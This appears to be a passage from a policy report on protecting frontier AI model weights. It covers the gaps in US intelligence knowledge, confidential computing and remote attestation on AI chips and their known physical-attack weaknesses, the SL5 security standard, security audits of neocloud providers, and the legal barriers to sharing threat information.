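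The warning did reach the decision-makers in government. The memo went to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop*, and Rubio warned Trump in person on the way to China in May. On 14 May, during that trip, Reuters reported that Lutnick's department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Some other approvals predated the memo. Trump later said he might have seen the intelligence, but "it didn't make much of an impact on me." Better channels between agencies would not have changed his reaction.

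Jan Goldman, a scholar who spent decades in US intelligence, blames the counterintelligence services more than the Commerce Department. In Factkeepers' *A Counterintelligence Expert Wonders Why the FBI and CIA Didn’t Stop Jensen* (2026), he notes that Commerce is not among the 18 agencies of the US intelligence community and that catching spies is not its main job. He asks whether the FBI and CIA gave a warning and, if so, whether somebody suppressed it. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, but Trump then pressed Nvidia to reinstate him and wrote that the government had no reason to believe his return posed a security risk.

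In two other cases the first known alarm came from the company or its staff. OpenAI's security team found the recording device in its executive conference room on 30 September, about two days after someone planted it. The company identified a suspect among its employees and called in the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* reports that prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with spying for a foreign state. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The company could establish most of this from its own cameras and records, but it needed the FBI to learn whether a foreign government was involved.

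In November a federal grand jury indicted a Russian man for acting as a foreign agent and spying on employees of a Silicon Valley technology company. A person familiar with the investigation identified the company as Palantir, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. Prosecutors say that his handlers recruited him through Telegram and that he photographed employees' laptop screens in a coffee shop near the office. CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* reports that on 3 September he allegedly followed an employee for nearly 30 miles until she called the emergency services. Police then contacted him, and the FBI later found a notebook with the addresses of ten employees. Nothing in the published account suggests that the agencies were watching him earlier, though they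 may have been. A source told Reuters that Palantir was unlikely to be the only such company that Russia had targeted, and the others would need to know what to look for.

Two further prosecutions involve technical secrets. In February 2026 the FBI arrested three engineers accused of stealing confidential data from Google and other companies and sending it to places including Iran, according to JNS's *Grand jury indicts three Silicon Valley engineers in alleged trade secrets theft*. The data concerned processor security and cryptography, according to RedState's *Federal Indictment Alleges Silicon Valley Engineers Sent Sensitive Processor Data to Iran* (2026), so it might help someone attack a chip as well as copy it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal* describes an earlier case involving seven categories of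 Google's AI trade secrets. Indictments like these give other companies a useful account of how insiders operate, but they come out only after the alleged theft.

Companies disagree with the government about how much help they get before that point. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives call the assistance one-sided.

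### What the agencies lack

American intelligence agencies know much less about AI models being trained in the US than about foreign threats. US law limits how far they can spy on American companies, while China's intelligence services face no such limits. Harris and Harris argue that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does. One former AI researcher told them, "The government doesn't really know what's going on in the labs." They published this in April 2025, before the NSA began its current work with Anthropic, so their account is probably less true of that company now.

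Executive Order 14409 closes only part of the gap. If it had been in force for Mythos Preview, 30 days of access would have begun almost two weeks after Anthropic's staff started using the model, when training would already have been well advanced. An agency that sees a nearly finished model can measure what the model does, but it learns much less about how earlier versions behaved or what the developer plans to train next.

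The agencies' other weakness is their knowledge of the commercial hardware that runs the models. Someone who knows how to sabotage a military facility does not necessarily know how a particular AI server, cooling system or network will respond to an attack. Harris and Harris propose having experienced attackers try to break into a single AI chip, or a group of eight on a simulated network, then fixing the flaws they find before building something larger. Harris and Harris's own site visit shows why the agencies would need the companies' help with this. The former operators could say how to disable the site and what it would cost, but they had to ask the security lead how long it would stay down.

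## What hardware security companies know

The companies that design and test AI hardware know most of what intelligence agencies don't know about it. They know which protections a chip has, what defeats them and roughly when a better version will be ready. Their customers often know little more than that a protection exists.

### Chip makers and the smaller companies around them

Security teams at the chip makers hold the largest share of this knowledge. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on protected computing for AI, lists versions of confidential computing from Intel, AMD and Arm for ordinary processors, and from Nvidia and Graphcore for AI chips. The teams behind these products have the full designs, private reports of flaws, and plans for unannounced chips.

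Several smaller companies specialize in parts of the problem. Tinfoil runs AI models inside these protections so that it cannot read its customers' prompts. ZeroRISC designs roots of trust, the small security circuits that hold a chip's identity and check its firmware. Lucid Computing sells a way to check where AI chips are. Thales and Utimaco make sealed modules that store cryptographic keys and can erase them if someone tampers with the case. Independent laboratories such as atsec test encryption equipment against US government standards, which lets them see design documents that buyers do not.

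### How remote attestation works

A developer that rents distant computers needs to know that confidential computing is really switched on before it sends the weights. Remote attestation is the usual way to check. It has four steps:

1. At the factory, the chip maker gives each device its own secret key. According to Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View*, which covers part of one of its AI server systems, only the device itself knows this key. Nvidia vouches for the key with a chain of certificates that ends at the company's own certificate authority.
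2. When the device starts, it calculates a fingerprint of its firmware, a short number that changes if anyone alters the firmware. It signs the fingerprint with the secret key. The signed report also contains a random number from whoever asked for it, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with known good values, which engineers call "golden measurements". In the arrangement that Intel describes, an Intel service checks the processor and an Nvidia service checks the AI chip.
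4. If everything matches, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights. If something does not match, the weights stay encrypted.

From then on, the hardware encrypts the weights wherever an outsider might try to read them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that this protection covers the processor, the AI chip's memory and the links between chips. The machine's operating system never has the encryption keys. *πCreds* (2026), a paper that relies on the same technology, notes that the protection slows many language-model workloads very little.

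A successful check shows that a genuine chip running maker-approved firmware signed the report. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* describes fields such as the chip's model, whether its firmware version matches the reference and whether secure boot is on. The developer cannot learn from these fields whether the approved firmware has an undiscovered flaw or who has physical access to the machine.

The check also depends heavily on one company, Nvidia, which makes the chip, certifies its key and runs a service that does the checking. Customers can run the comparison on their own computers instead, but Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* explains that the company also hosts the known good values used in it. Attestation therefore reduces how much a developer has to trust the data center's owner, but requires more trust in the chip maker.

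A failed check does not prove an attack either. Nvidia warned customers that some of its Hopper chips could fail attestation after a routine memory repair, because the repair permanently changed the physical measurements and older drivers did not recognise the change. A developer that had missed the warning might have suspected sabotage and, if the chips were at a site in another country, accused the host.

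Location needs a separate check, and the usual proposal relies on timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. A slow network can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. The method can show that a chip is not on another continent, but not which building it is in.

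### What fails when someone can touch the machine

Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* (2026) that confidential computing is meant to stay secure even if an attacker controls all the software on a computer. In October 2025, they showed that it does not stay secure if the attacker can also physically access the hardware.

Researchers used ordinary electronic equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel's and AMD's protections. In some cases these included attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they could also use those keys to undermine Nvidia's protection and run AI workloads without any protection. *πCreds* states that taking the attestation key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

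The chip makers did not dispute the result. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD does not plan a fix, because the product is not designed to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists three recent generations of Intel server processors that the research applies to. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), fixing the underlying weakness requires changing the encryption circuits inside the processor, so a software update would not be enough.

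Neither company had hidden this limit, and AMD had listed it in a technical paper. A developer with a hardware specialist on staff could have known about it for years. But an official who looked only at the web page for Nvidia's attestation tools would have read "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure". One person who reads the technical papers could close this information gap.

Chip makers learn about some flaws before they are made public. AMD thanks Chuang and colleagues for taking part in coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a manufacturer about a flaw privately before they publish. Until publication, the chip makers and perhaps a few large cloud companies know that a guarantee is weaker than it looks, but most other customers don't. Some secrecy is reasonable because an early announcement would also help attackers. But a government that approved a new site during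 this period could be relying on a protection that its maker knew someone had broken.

Some attacks do not require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting a root secret from one older generation of AMD server processors with software alone. The keys that the processor uses to prove its identity depend on that secret. The result does not show that newer generations have the same problem. Still, "supports attestation" is too vague a condition for a contract or an export licence, which would need to name the processor generation and the firmware version.

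### Management chips and the wait for better protection

Most servers contain a small extra computer, the baseboard management controller, that lets staff restart, update and repair the machine remotely, even when the main processor is off. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, lists it as one of the routes an attacker could use to reach an AI chip's settings. Taiwan's ASPEED is by far the largest supplier of these controllers, though Nuvoton and others also make them. A serious flaw in ASPEED's designs could therefore affect servers from many brands at once.

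A server maker can look up which controller it used, but a developer that rents the server usually cannot, and the government may not have complete information either. In his essay for IFP, a think tank, Nevo proposes that the Commerce Department trace AI hardware from factory to data centre and identify parts that come from a single source. His proposal suggests that no one has yet mapped the supply chain this way.

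Chip makers also know how long customers will have to wait for better protection. Thiergart and colleagues write only that hardware security features take "years" to develop. Even after a chip ships, customers may have to wait for cloud services to support its security features. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia's first AI chip with confidential computing shipped in 2023, and Google announced support for it in its managed container service about two years later, in May 2025. Other cloud services may have been quicker. Only Nvidia knows how long the design work before 2023 took.

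### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025, is the most organised attempt to gather this knowledge in one place. It aims to give American developers the option of reaching SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes it as a project inside the institute, which is a think tank. Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, led the group with Lisa Thiergart. Thiergart said in May 2025 that it had about 40 members. By March 2026, its technical track alone had 100.

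An executive track brings together decision-makers from developers, data centre operators, chip providers and government. The technical track has working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. The people thanked in the first version of the standard include the security chiefs of OpenAI and the neocloud Fluidstack, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. They also include the chief executives of ZeroRISC, Tinfoil and Lucid Computing.

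Nobody on that list works for Nvidia, AMD or Intel. The list was unfinished and included only people who wanted their names published, so chip makers may well have contributed without being named. In July 2026, Thiergart presented the standard at a government workshop on data centre security. The agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists speakers from Qualcomm, Amazon's cloud business and the server maker HPE, but again none from those three companies. The standard requires a lot of work from their engineers, so their public absence matters more than that of most other companies.

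### Why the standard starts with the slowest work

Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that organisations must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings and buying hardware. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A company can tighten its password rules in a few weeks, but it needs longer to add shielding to a finished building and cannot add a security circuit to a finished chip.

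The standard is so demanding because it is meant to stop an operation that Thiergart and colleagues describe as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They want to isolate the developer's most sensitive network from the outside world and keep the weights in even more isolated areas within it, where hardware limits how fast data can leave. If the limit is low enough, a thief who gets past every other defence would still need an impractically long time to copy the model.

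Each AI chip inside these areas would need an identity key from the factory, memory that the host computer cannot read, encrypted links to other chips and defences against physical tampering. It would also have to refuse to run unsigned code. Current products do not meet all these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the protection of the ordinary processor beside them. Chuang and colleagues had exploited a similar dependence when they used keys from Intel and AMD processors to undermine Nvidia's protection.

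An attacker might also use signed code to extract data by combining several approved operations that are each harmless alone. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest either having the firmware enforce an approved order of operations or running only larger blocks of code that someone has checked as a whole. The second option needs no help from the chip maker, but it could complicate the developer's work.

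Everything else depends on the chip maker, which has to include security features in the design before tapeout, the point at which it sends the finished design to the factory. After that, a buyer can only choose among the chips that exist. Under the standard, buyers should therefore raise their requirements while the chip is still in design, write them into the purchase contract and test a sample on delivery. A developer must then tell its supplier years in advance how it expects to protect future models, though it might prefer to keep this from a company that also supplies its rivals. The supplier must spend money on protections that most of its customers have not asked for.

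Part of the wait may be avoidable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers changes to AI chips ranging from new software to custom hardware, including a secure enclosure, and finds that developers would have to give up some security to deploy faster. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that SL5 sites can be built today with proven technology if they only run finished models.

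RAND's claim is compatible with the Task Force's long timetable because RAND's design fixes the software, allows few outside connections and lets hardly anyone enter. That could suit an emergency service or a military user, but not researchers who change their code every day. The Task Force is mainly concerned with those researchers because it expects the most valuable models to be the ones developers use internally for AI research. RAND also recommends detailed design and prototyping first, so its claim that the sites are feasible still needs a practical test. Lower security levels are much quicker to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 measures that a company could put in place within six to 12 months.

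A private company cannot achieve some parts of SL5, however early it starts. The government reserves its best network encryption devices for its own agencies and contractors, and a company without a government contract cannot use the government's programme of trusted chip factories. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private background checks are good enough. They leave open whether the government would have to help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

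Thiergart now heads Security Level 5, which has become a separate organisation and is building a mock SL5 data centre with developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research training programme MATS. The SL5 standard is still a voluntary draft. NIST has also issued a draft on AI data centre security, which is voluntary for companies, and took comments on it until 25 September 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that earlier NIST publications have ended up in government contracts. If this draft does too, chip makers would have a commercial reason to add features that only a few developers want today.

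### Storing weights in a foreign data centre

Suppose an American developer wants to serve customers in the Gulf from a rented data centre there. The chips support attestation, and the site's owner offers this as assurance that the model's weights will be safe. Whether attestation is enough depends mostly on who controls the building.

Attestation and confidential computing protect well against a dishonest administrator who works through software, but poorly against a host government that can send its own technicians into the server hall. *TEE Anchor* reasonably argues that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better than other places, because an attacker must first reach the machine. This helps only if the guards are not on the attacker's side. A developer can usually assume that in Virginia, but guards abroad may answer to a state that wants the weights for itself.

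A stolen attestation key could also do damage beyond the machine it came from. The thief could use it to forge a report for an unprotected computer, and the developer would then send that computer the key to the weights. Chip makers can revoke a stolen key, but only once somebody knows about the theft. A timing check that relies on the stolen key might not help, since the thief could answer from a nearby computer. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the narrower problem of assuring a customer that a protected machine runs in a particular data centre. This assurance would make a stolen key harder to use elsewhere, but it would not reveal what people inside that data centre were doing.

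The case for allowing the site is that a government caught stealing weights could lose its supply of American chips, and with it an industry that it has paid billions to attract. This is a real deterrent, but only if the host expects the theft to be detected. The developer would need its own people in the hall and tamper sensors that report directly to it. The SL5 standard requires at least two vetted people to be present in the most sensitive areas at all times, but a foreign security service might ignore that rule even if the landlord accepted it.

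On the public evidence, attestation alone should not be enough for weights whose theft would do serious harm. It is probably enough for a model that is no more capable than those anyone can already download. For models in between, the answer may depend on whether anyone has privately reported a flaw in that generation of chips, and on when a version that resists physical attack will go on sale. Only the chip maker knows these two facts. If the better chip were a year away, an official might approve the site for weaker models now and reconsider later. The official should ask for test results as well as the company's word, because the chip maker earns money when the site is approved.

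## What cloud builders know

Cloud builders know some things that a chip's attestation report doesn't show, such as who owns the building, who can enter the server hall and who pays for the machines. They usually know much less about the models that run there. Tests in 2026 suggest that some builders also know too little about their own security.

### Why developers rent from neoclouds

AI chips are one product among many for a hyperscaler, but a neocloud depends on them and competes largely on how soon it can have a cluster running. In theCUBE's interview *Jordan Nanos, SemiAnalysis*, an analyst who rates these companies said that fast delivery was essential to the business and that OpenAI and Anthropic were driving much of the demand.

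Developers rent from both hyperscalers and neoclouds mainly because chips are scarce, and a single supplier may not have enough free when a training run is due to start. Even hyperscalers rent from neoclouds. Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month this way in late 2024, according to *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024). *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Nvidia among neoclouds' current tenants. Meta combines rented capacity with its own clusters, according to a statement in SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ Quotes*.

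The market is also crowded. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Nanos works, listed 131 companies when it began rating them. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* notes that brokers and aggregators operate alongside the companies that run the machines. A developer that uses several suppliers therefore spreads knowledge of its work among them and their subcontractors.

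### Customers, equipment, faults and intrusions

The builder has the contracts and bills, so it knows which company rents which chips and for how long. But the name on the contract may belong to a reseller. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for chip smuggling, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Nvidia's sales records would show a buyer in Singapore, while Megaspeed's records should show who rented the chips. Some operators also hold data on their tenants' customers. Nanos and colleagues found such data on one provider's monitoring system, though nothing suggests the provider used it to check who those customers were.

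The builder also has the site plans. It knows where the power enters, which cooling units have a backup and which component would stop the whole site if it failed. Any estimate of what a physical attack would cost depends on these details.

A cloud builder's purchase records show who supplied its equipment, but not always who made the parts inside. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, finds that a few vendors with opaque supply chains provide the power units, cooling controllers and fire suppression controls. American companies also buy circuit boards, optical parts and, more recently, liquid cooling technology from Chinese manufacturers. An intelligence service may suspect one of these manufacturers without knowing which sites bought from it, while the builder knows what it bought but has no particular reason to suspect the manufacturer.

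Cloud operators are the first to learn of faults and outages. Brookings records that after the Iranian strikes of March 2026, Amazon confirmed structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from its fire suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site supported American military and intelligence operations. Amazon is better placed than any outsider to know whether it had military or intelligence customers there.

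Some of the people who need to know how a data centre behaves work outside the AI industry. In September 2025 the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid found that the models and procedures for connecting large data centres were inadequate. The American Security Project reports that months later, data centres began disconnecting unexpectedly from two of the main US grids, and grid operators changed how they model and monitor these sites. The data centres' engineers could probably have told the operators earlier how the sites' protective equipment would react to a grid disturbance.

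Intrusions are harder to count. American Security Project says that operators rarely report physical break-ins to the authorities because no general rule requires it, and because no single agency is responsible for data centres, which are not designated as critical infrastructure. An operator may treat a break-in as an ordinary burglary without knowing that the same people have already visited several other sites. IAPS, drawing on 21 experts, gives priority to attacks where several vendors share responsibility for defence. In those cases the builder may see a strange fault and the equipment maker may know its cause, without either suspecting an attack.

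### What an operator can infer about a training run

A cloud company that manages a cluster for a customer may see project names, storage use and the number of requests to each model. The leading developers avoid this by renting "bare metal", whole machines that they run themselves. According to Nanos and colleagues, these developers also insist on "zero-trust" rules, under which nobody gets access by default, and generally give the cloud company read-only access to certain information. The company can then see only power draw, hardware faults and the volume of network traffic.

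From these it can work out an upper limit on the computing that a training run used. It multiplies the number of chips (N) by each chip's peak speed (P) and the time they ran (T):

computing used ≤ N × P × T

An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,832 on the performance measure in US export rules, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The score is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, so the peak speed at 16 bits is about 990 trillion operations per second. A tenant running 10,000 of these chips for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at that precision. The actual total is often less than half of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

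Power draw offers a clue to the kind of work a cluster is doing. A large training run tends to keep the chips steadily busy for weeks, whereas the load from serving users rises and falls with demand. If one machine fails and power use drops across the whole cluster, the machines were probably working on a single job. Neither sign is conclusive, since a developer can mix training with other work or run long research jobs that look similar from outside.

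The operator cannot tell what the tenant is training, because the same amount of computing could produce one large language model, a video generator or hundreds of small experiments. The amount is also a weak indicator of how dangerous the result will be, since Anthropic attributed much of its recent acceleration to research ideas. If the developer splits its work between operators, each sees only its own part. The same problem arises when someone spreads a distillation campaign over several clouds.

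The volume of network traffic could help detect a theft of model weights, but a cloud operator that noticed a very large transfer would not know whether the developer had authorised it. The developer would know, but might not see the transfer if the thief used equipment that the operator controls. They could resolve this with a phone call if each knew whom to contact at the other.

### SemiAnalysis's security tests

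Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and many smaller offerings more lightly. Each provider let them use a cluster as a customer would. They audited its software and settings, measured its performance and simulated hardware failures. They also interviewed providers and their customers. In earlier rounds they had mainly checked whether software was up to date, but this time they did full security audits. They looked only for weaknesses that were already public, some for more than three years, so a competent attacker could have found the same ones.

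| Kind of weakness | What one customer could do |
|---|---|
| Poor separation of networks, storage or monitoring | See information about other customers |
| Weak barriers between customers sharing a server | Take control of the server and attack its other users |
| Internal services open to the wrong people | Read other customers' data, including traffic to AI models |
| Several of these together, at one provider | Run code on another customer's machines |

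The testers demonstrated the most serious attack only between two accounts they controlled. The weaknesses exposed information about banks, telecoms companies, universities, research institutes, AI companies and, in one case, the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the world's ten largest economies. The testers did not name the country.

The testers describe finding the agency through a provider's monitoring system. The screen was supposed to show each customer only its own machines, but the access key behind it could read every customer's logs and measurements, including how hard the chips were working, what projects were called and how many requests went to AI models. Nothing in the account suggests that the testers read the agency's documents or that anyone stole them. But a hostile intelligence service could use such data to tell when the agency was running a large job.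 The provider fixed the fault within a week, and presumably neither the provider nor the agency had known about it before.

At another provider, the software was more than two years out of date. One of the provider's tenants sells public access to AI models. An attacker could have read the prompts of that company's users and possibly altered the answers. Altered answers are especially dangerous when the user is an AI agent that runs commands from them. The provider fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months. The model users were two companies removed from the weak point and had little chance of discovering it.

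Renting whole machines removes the danger from other customers on the same server, which is one reason the largest developers do it. But tenants may still share networks, storage and management equipment. On at least one machine, the testers found that a customer could reach the small computer inside the network card that helps keep customers apart. Wiping the server does not wipe this computer, so a malicious tenant could leave something behind for the next one.

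Despite the title, the published cases are better evidence that some providers had serious weaknesses than that most did. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells research on the cloud market and invites companies to license its ratings. The ratings matter to providers too, and CoreWeave advertises its top score on a page titled *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating*. In a notice published with Patel, Chen and Nishball's *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (2025), SemiAnalysis has said that payments from clients do not influence its ratings.

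The sample could make the market look more or less secure than it is. Providers that expected to do badly may have refused access, in which case the rest of the market is worse. But one provider blamed a missing protection on its rush to hand over a cluster that was not yet ready for customers, so some test clusters may have been less secure than those sold to customers. The best reason to believe the individual findings is that providers confirmed many fixes.

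Cloud companies don't always welcome such findings. In April 2026, one provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword its published description of a weakness from a November 2025 test, saying it could hurt the brand. When providers were slow to respond or hostile, the testers sometimes told the providers' customers and investors. That seems to have worked, but it depends on a private ratings firm choosing to contact them.

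### Early warnings from chip makers

Through its embargo programme, Nvidia tells enrolled cloud companies about flaws before making them public. Members keep the information confidential and use the time to prepare a fix. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* reports that the cloud company Vultr joined after SemiAnalysis gave it feedback, and that Vultr's approach to AMD seems to have prompted AMD to develop a similar programme. Some companies may be outside these programmes only because they haven't thought to ask.

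A cloud company that gets no advance notice of a flaw has to wait for the public announcement, which attackers can read the same day. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Response* says its security team publishes a detailed bulletin, but someone at the cloud company has to notice it. Only a few of the neoclouds that Nanos and colleagues tested tracked bulletins automatically. The others mostly installed patches on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. Because Mythos Preview could turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit within hours, a monthly schedule can leave customers exposed for weeks.

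Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, thinks secrecy no longer helps with flaws found by AI. He argues that if one researcher's model can find a flaw, so can everyone else's, and he calls handling such flaws on a private list "a waste of time for everybody". His argument is strongest for open-source software like Linux, which anyone can inspect. A chip maker's private firmware is harder for outsiders to examine, so an embargo there probably still delays attackers. Early notice only helps companies that install the fix. In 2026 the testers could still exploit a flaw that Nvidia had fixed in its software in 2025.

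Microsoft and Google pay outsiders who report flaws in the companies' own systems, with rewards that can reach six figures. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud, Together, that had a paid programme. The others offered at best a contact address.

### Identity checks on cloud customers

American banks must verify their customers' identities, but no comparable general rule appears to be in force for American cloud companies. In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report certain transactions that could help foreigners train large AI models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained. In May 2026, *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a page by the identity-check vendor VOVE ID, still described the final rule as unpublished.

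Congress has not filled the gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. The act would let BIS control remote use of chips as well as their export. A separate bill from Josh Gottheimer (House of Representatives, 2026) would make American cloud companies check whether certain foreign entities were using US data centres to train AI models.

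BIS then regulated remote access without a new law. Its rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that the site gives companies from China, Russia and other listed countries more computing power than about 758 H100 chips provide. This limit is a tiny fraction of the largest clusters' capacity. Data centres that already exceed it for such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

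The chip seller must collect the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns each one. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Customer information therefore passes from cloud builders to chip sellers and, on request, to the government. Nvidia has gone further and will no longer sell to companies that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

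The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, so it applies to an American neocloud's site in Malaysia but not to its site in Texas, even if both serve the same customer. The rule may also be vulnerable in court. BIS previously advised that providing computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether current law lets BIS impose every part of the rule.

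The rule also covers indirect access. According to WilmerHale, it can apply when a permitted customer uses the chips to train a model for a restricted company. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement. An operator that rents out bare metal can check who owns its customer, but it cannot see what the customer is training or for whom, so it can report little about either beyond what the customer tells it.

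## Why the knowledge does not move

The remote access rule makes cloud builders pass on the identities of certain customers. The four groups have no such duty for most of the other facts they hold, so those facts move only if somebody chooses to send them. There are six obstacles to sharing: classification; trade secrets, contracts and securities law; liability and privacy law; competition law; limits on what US intelligence agencies may collect about American companies; and self-interest. Some of these forbid sharing, while others mostly make people afraid to share. A regulator can often ease these fears with a letter, but lifting a ban usually takes Congress or the president.

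### Classification

US officials can normally share classified information only with someone who has a security clearance, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and needs the information for government work. To hold classified material on its premises, a company also needs a facility clearance. An agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company for this clearance and show that it needs access, because the company cannot apply on its own. Foreign ownership complicates the process. Non-citizens cannot normally hold a personal clearance, which is awkward for AI developers, who recruit worldwide.

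Giving a chief executive a security clearance has limited benefit. If she learns that a hostile state can compromise a particular power controller, she is not allowed to tell the uncleared engineers who would have to replace it, or to explain to the supplier why she no longer wants it. A neocloud without government contracts may have nobody to sponsor a clearance.

Officials can still remove the source and method from a secret report and release the rest. The 2015 information-sharing law requires agencies to have procedures for sharing threat information in both classified and unclassified form, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. The government's automated feed of warnings can include a fact that came from a classified operation, provided the fact itself is unclassified. An agency head can also authorise disclosing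 classified information to uncleared people when there is an imminent threat to life.

In 2025 Anthropic described building a filter for dangerous questions about nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American arsenal. The agency's experts wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's technical staff could see, so the engineers could build the filter without learning the secrets behind the list. Someone at the agency had to know both what was secret and what an AI engineer could use.

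Classification rarely stops a developer from talking about its own discoveries, because the government can generally classify only information it owns or controls. (Nuclear weapons design is the main exception, since US law treats it as restricted from the moment it exists.) A developer that finds a dangerous cyber capability can therefore tell officials the same day, but it may have more trouble getting an answer.

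The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving developers more access to the government's personnel vetting and penetration testing programmes. It rates this kind of voluntary collaboration as the weakest of its four options for security, but among the least burdensome for companies.

### Trade secrets, contracts and securities law

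US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a chip maker that circulates its designs carelessly could lose the protection. Companies therefore share such information under confidentiality agreements, which usually bar the recipient from passing it on, even to a third company that needs it more.

A neocloud enrolled in Nvidia's early-warning programme for cloud companies, for example, might learn that one of the chip's protections has failed, and that a tenant relies on it to guard its model weights. The neocloud has promised confidentiality, so it cannot warn the tenant without Nvidia's permission. Nvidia can tell the tenant or a government official whenever it likes. Contracts of this sort seldom prevent the owner of the information from sharing it.

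The law also makes it fairly safe to give trade secrets to the government, since federal employees who disclose them without authority can face criminal charges. A company employee may reveal a trade secret to an official in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law. But this does not help an employee worried about something dangerous but legal, and an alarming test result is usually legal.

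Securities law restricts sharing less than company lawyers sometimes suggest. Regulation FD stops listed companies, such as Nvidia or CoreWeave, from giving important unpublished information to selected investors and analysts, but it does not stop them from telling an agency, or a supplier that has agreed to keep the information confidential. A 2023 rule requires listed companies to publicly report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The Attorney General can allow a delay if publication would endanger national security or public safety. The rule does not forbid private warnings to a cloud builder or agency, though a cautious legal department may want to settle what the company will publish before anyone talks to outsiders.

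### Liability and privacy law

A company that shares information about an attack risks lawsuits from customers whose data was in the shared logs, from shareholders who learn that its security was poor, or from anyone it wrongly names as the attacker. Before Congress acted in 2015, general counsels in almost every sector advised against sharing, according to Lawfare. Their advice discouraged sharing even where there was no real legal risk.

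CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) describes how, in May 2000, an information-sharing group for financial companies learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus reached an estimated 10% of all internet-connected devices and caused billions of dollars in damage. CNAS attributes the group's silence to legal fears but offers no evidence for this. The group may have had no habit of calling the government, or nobody whose job it was to call.

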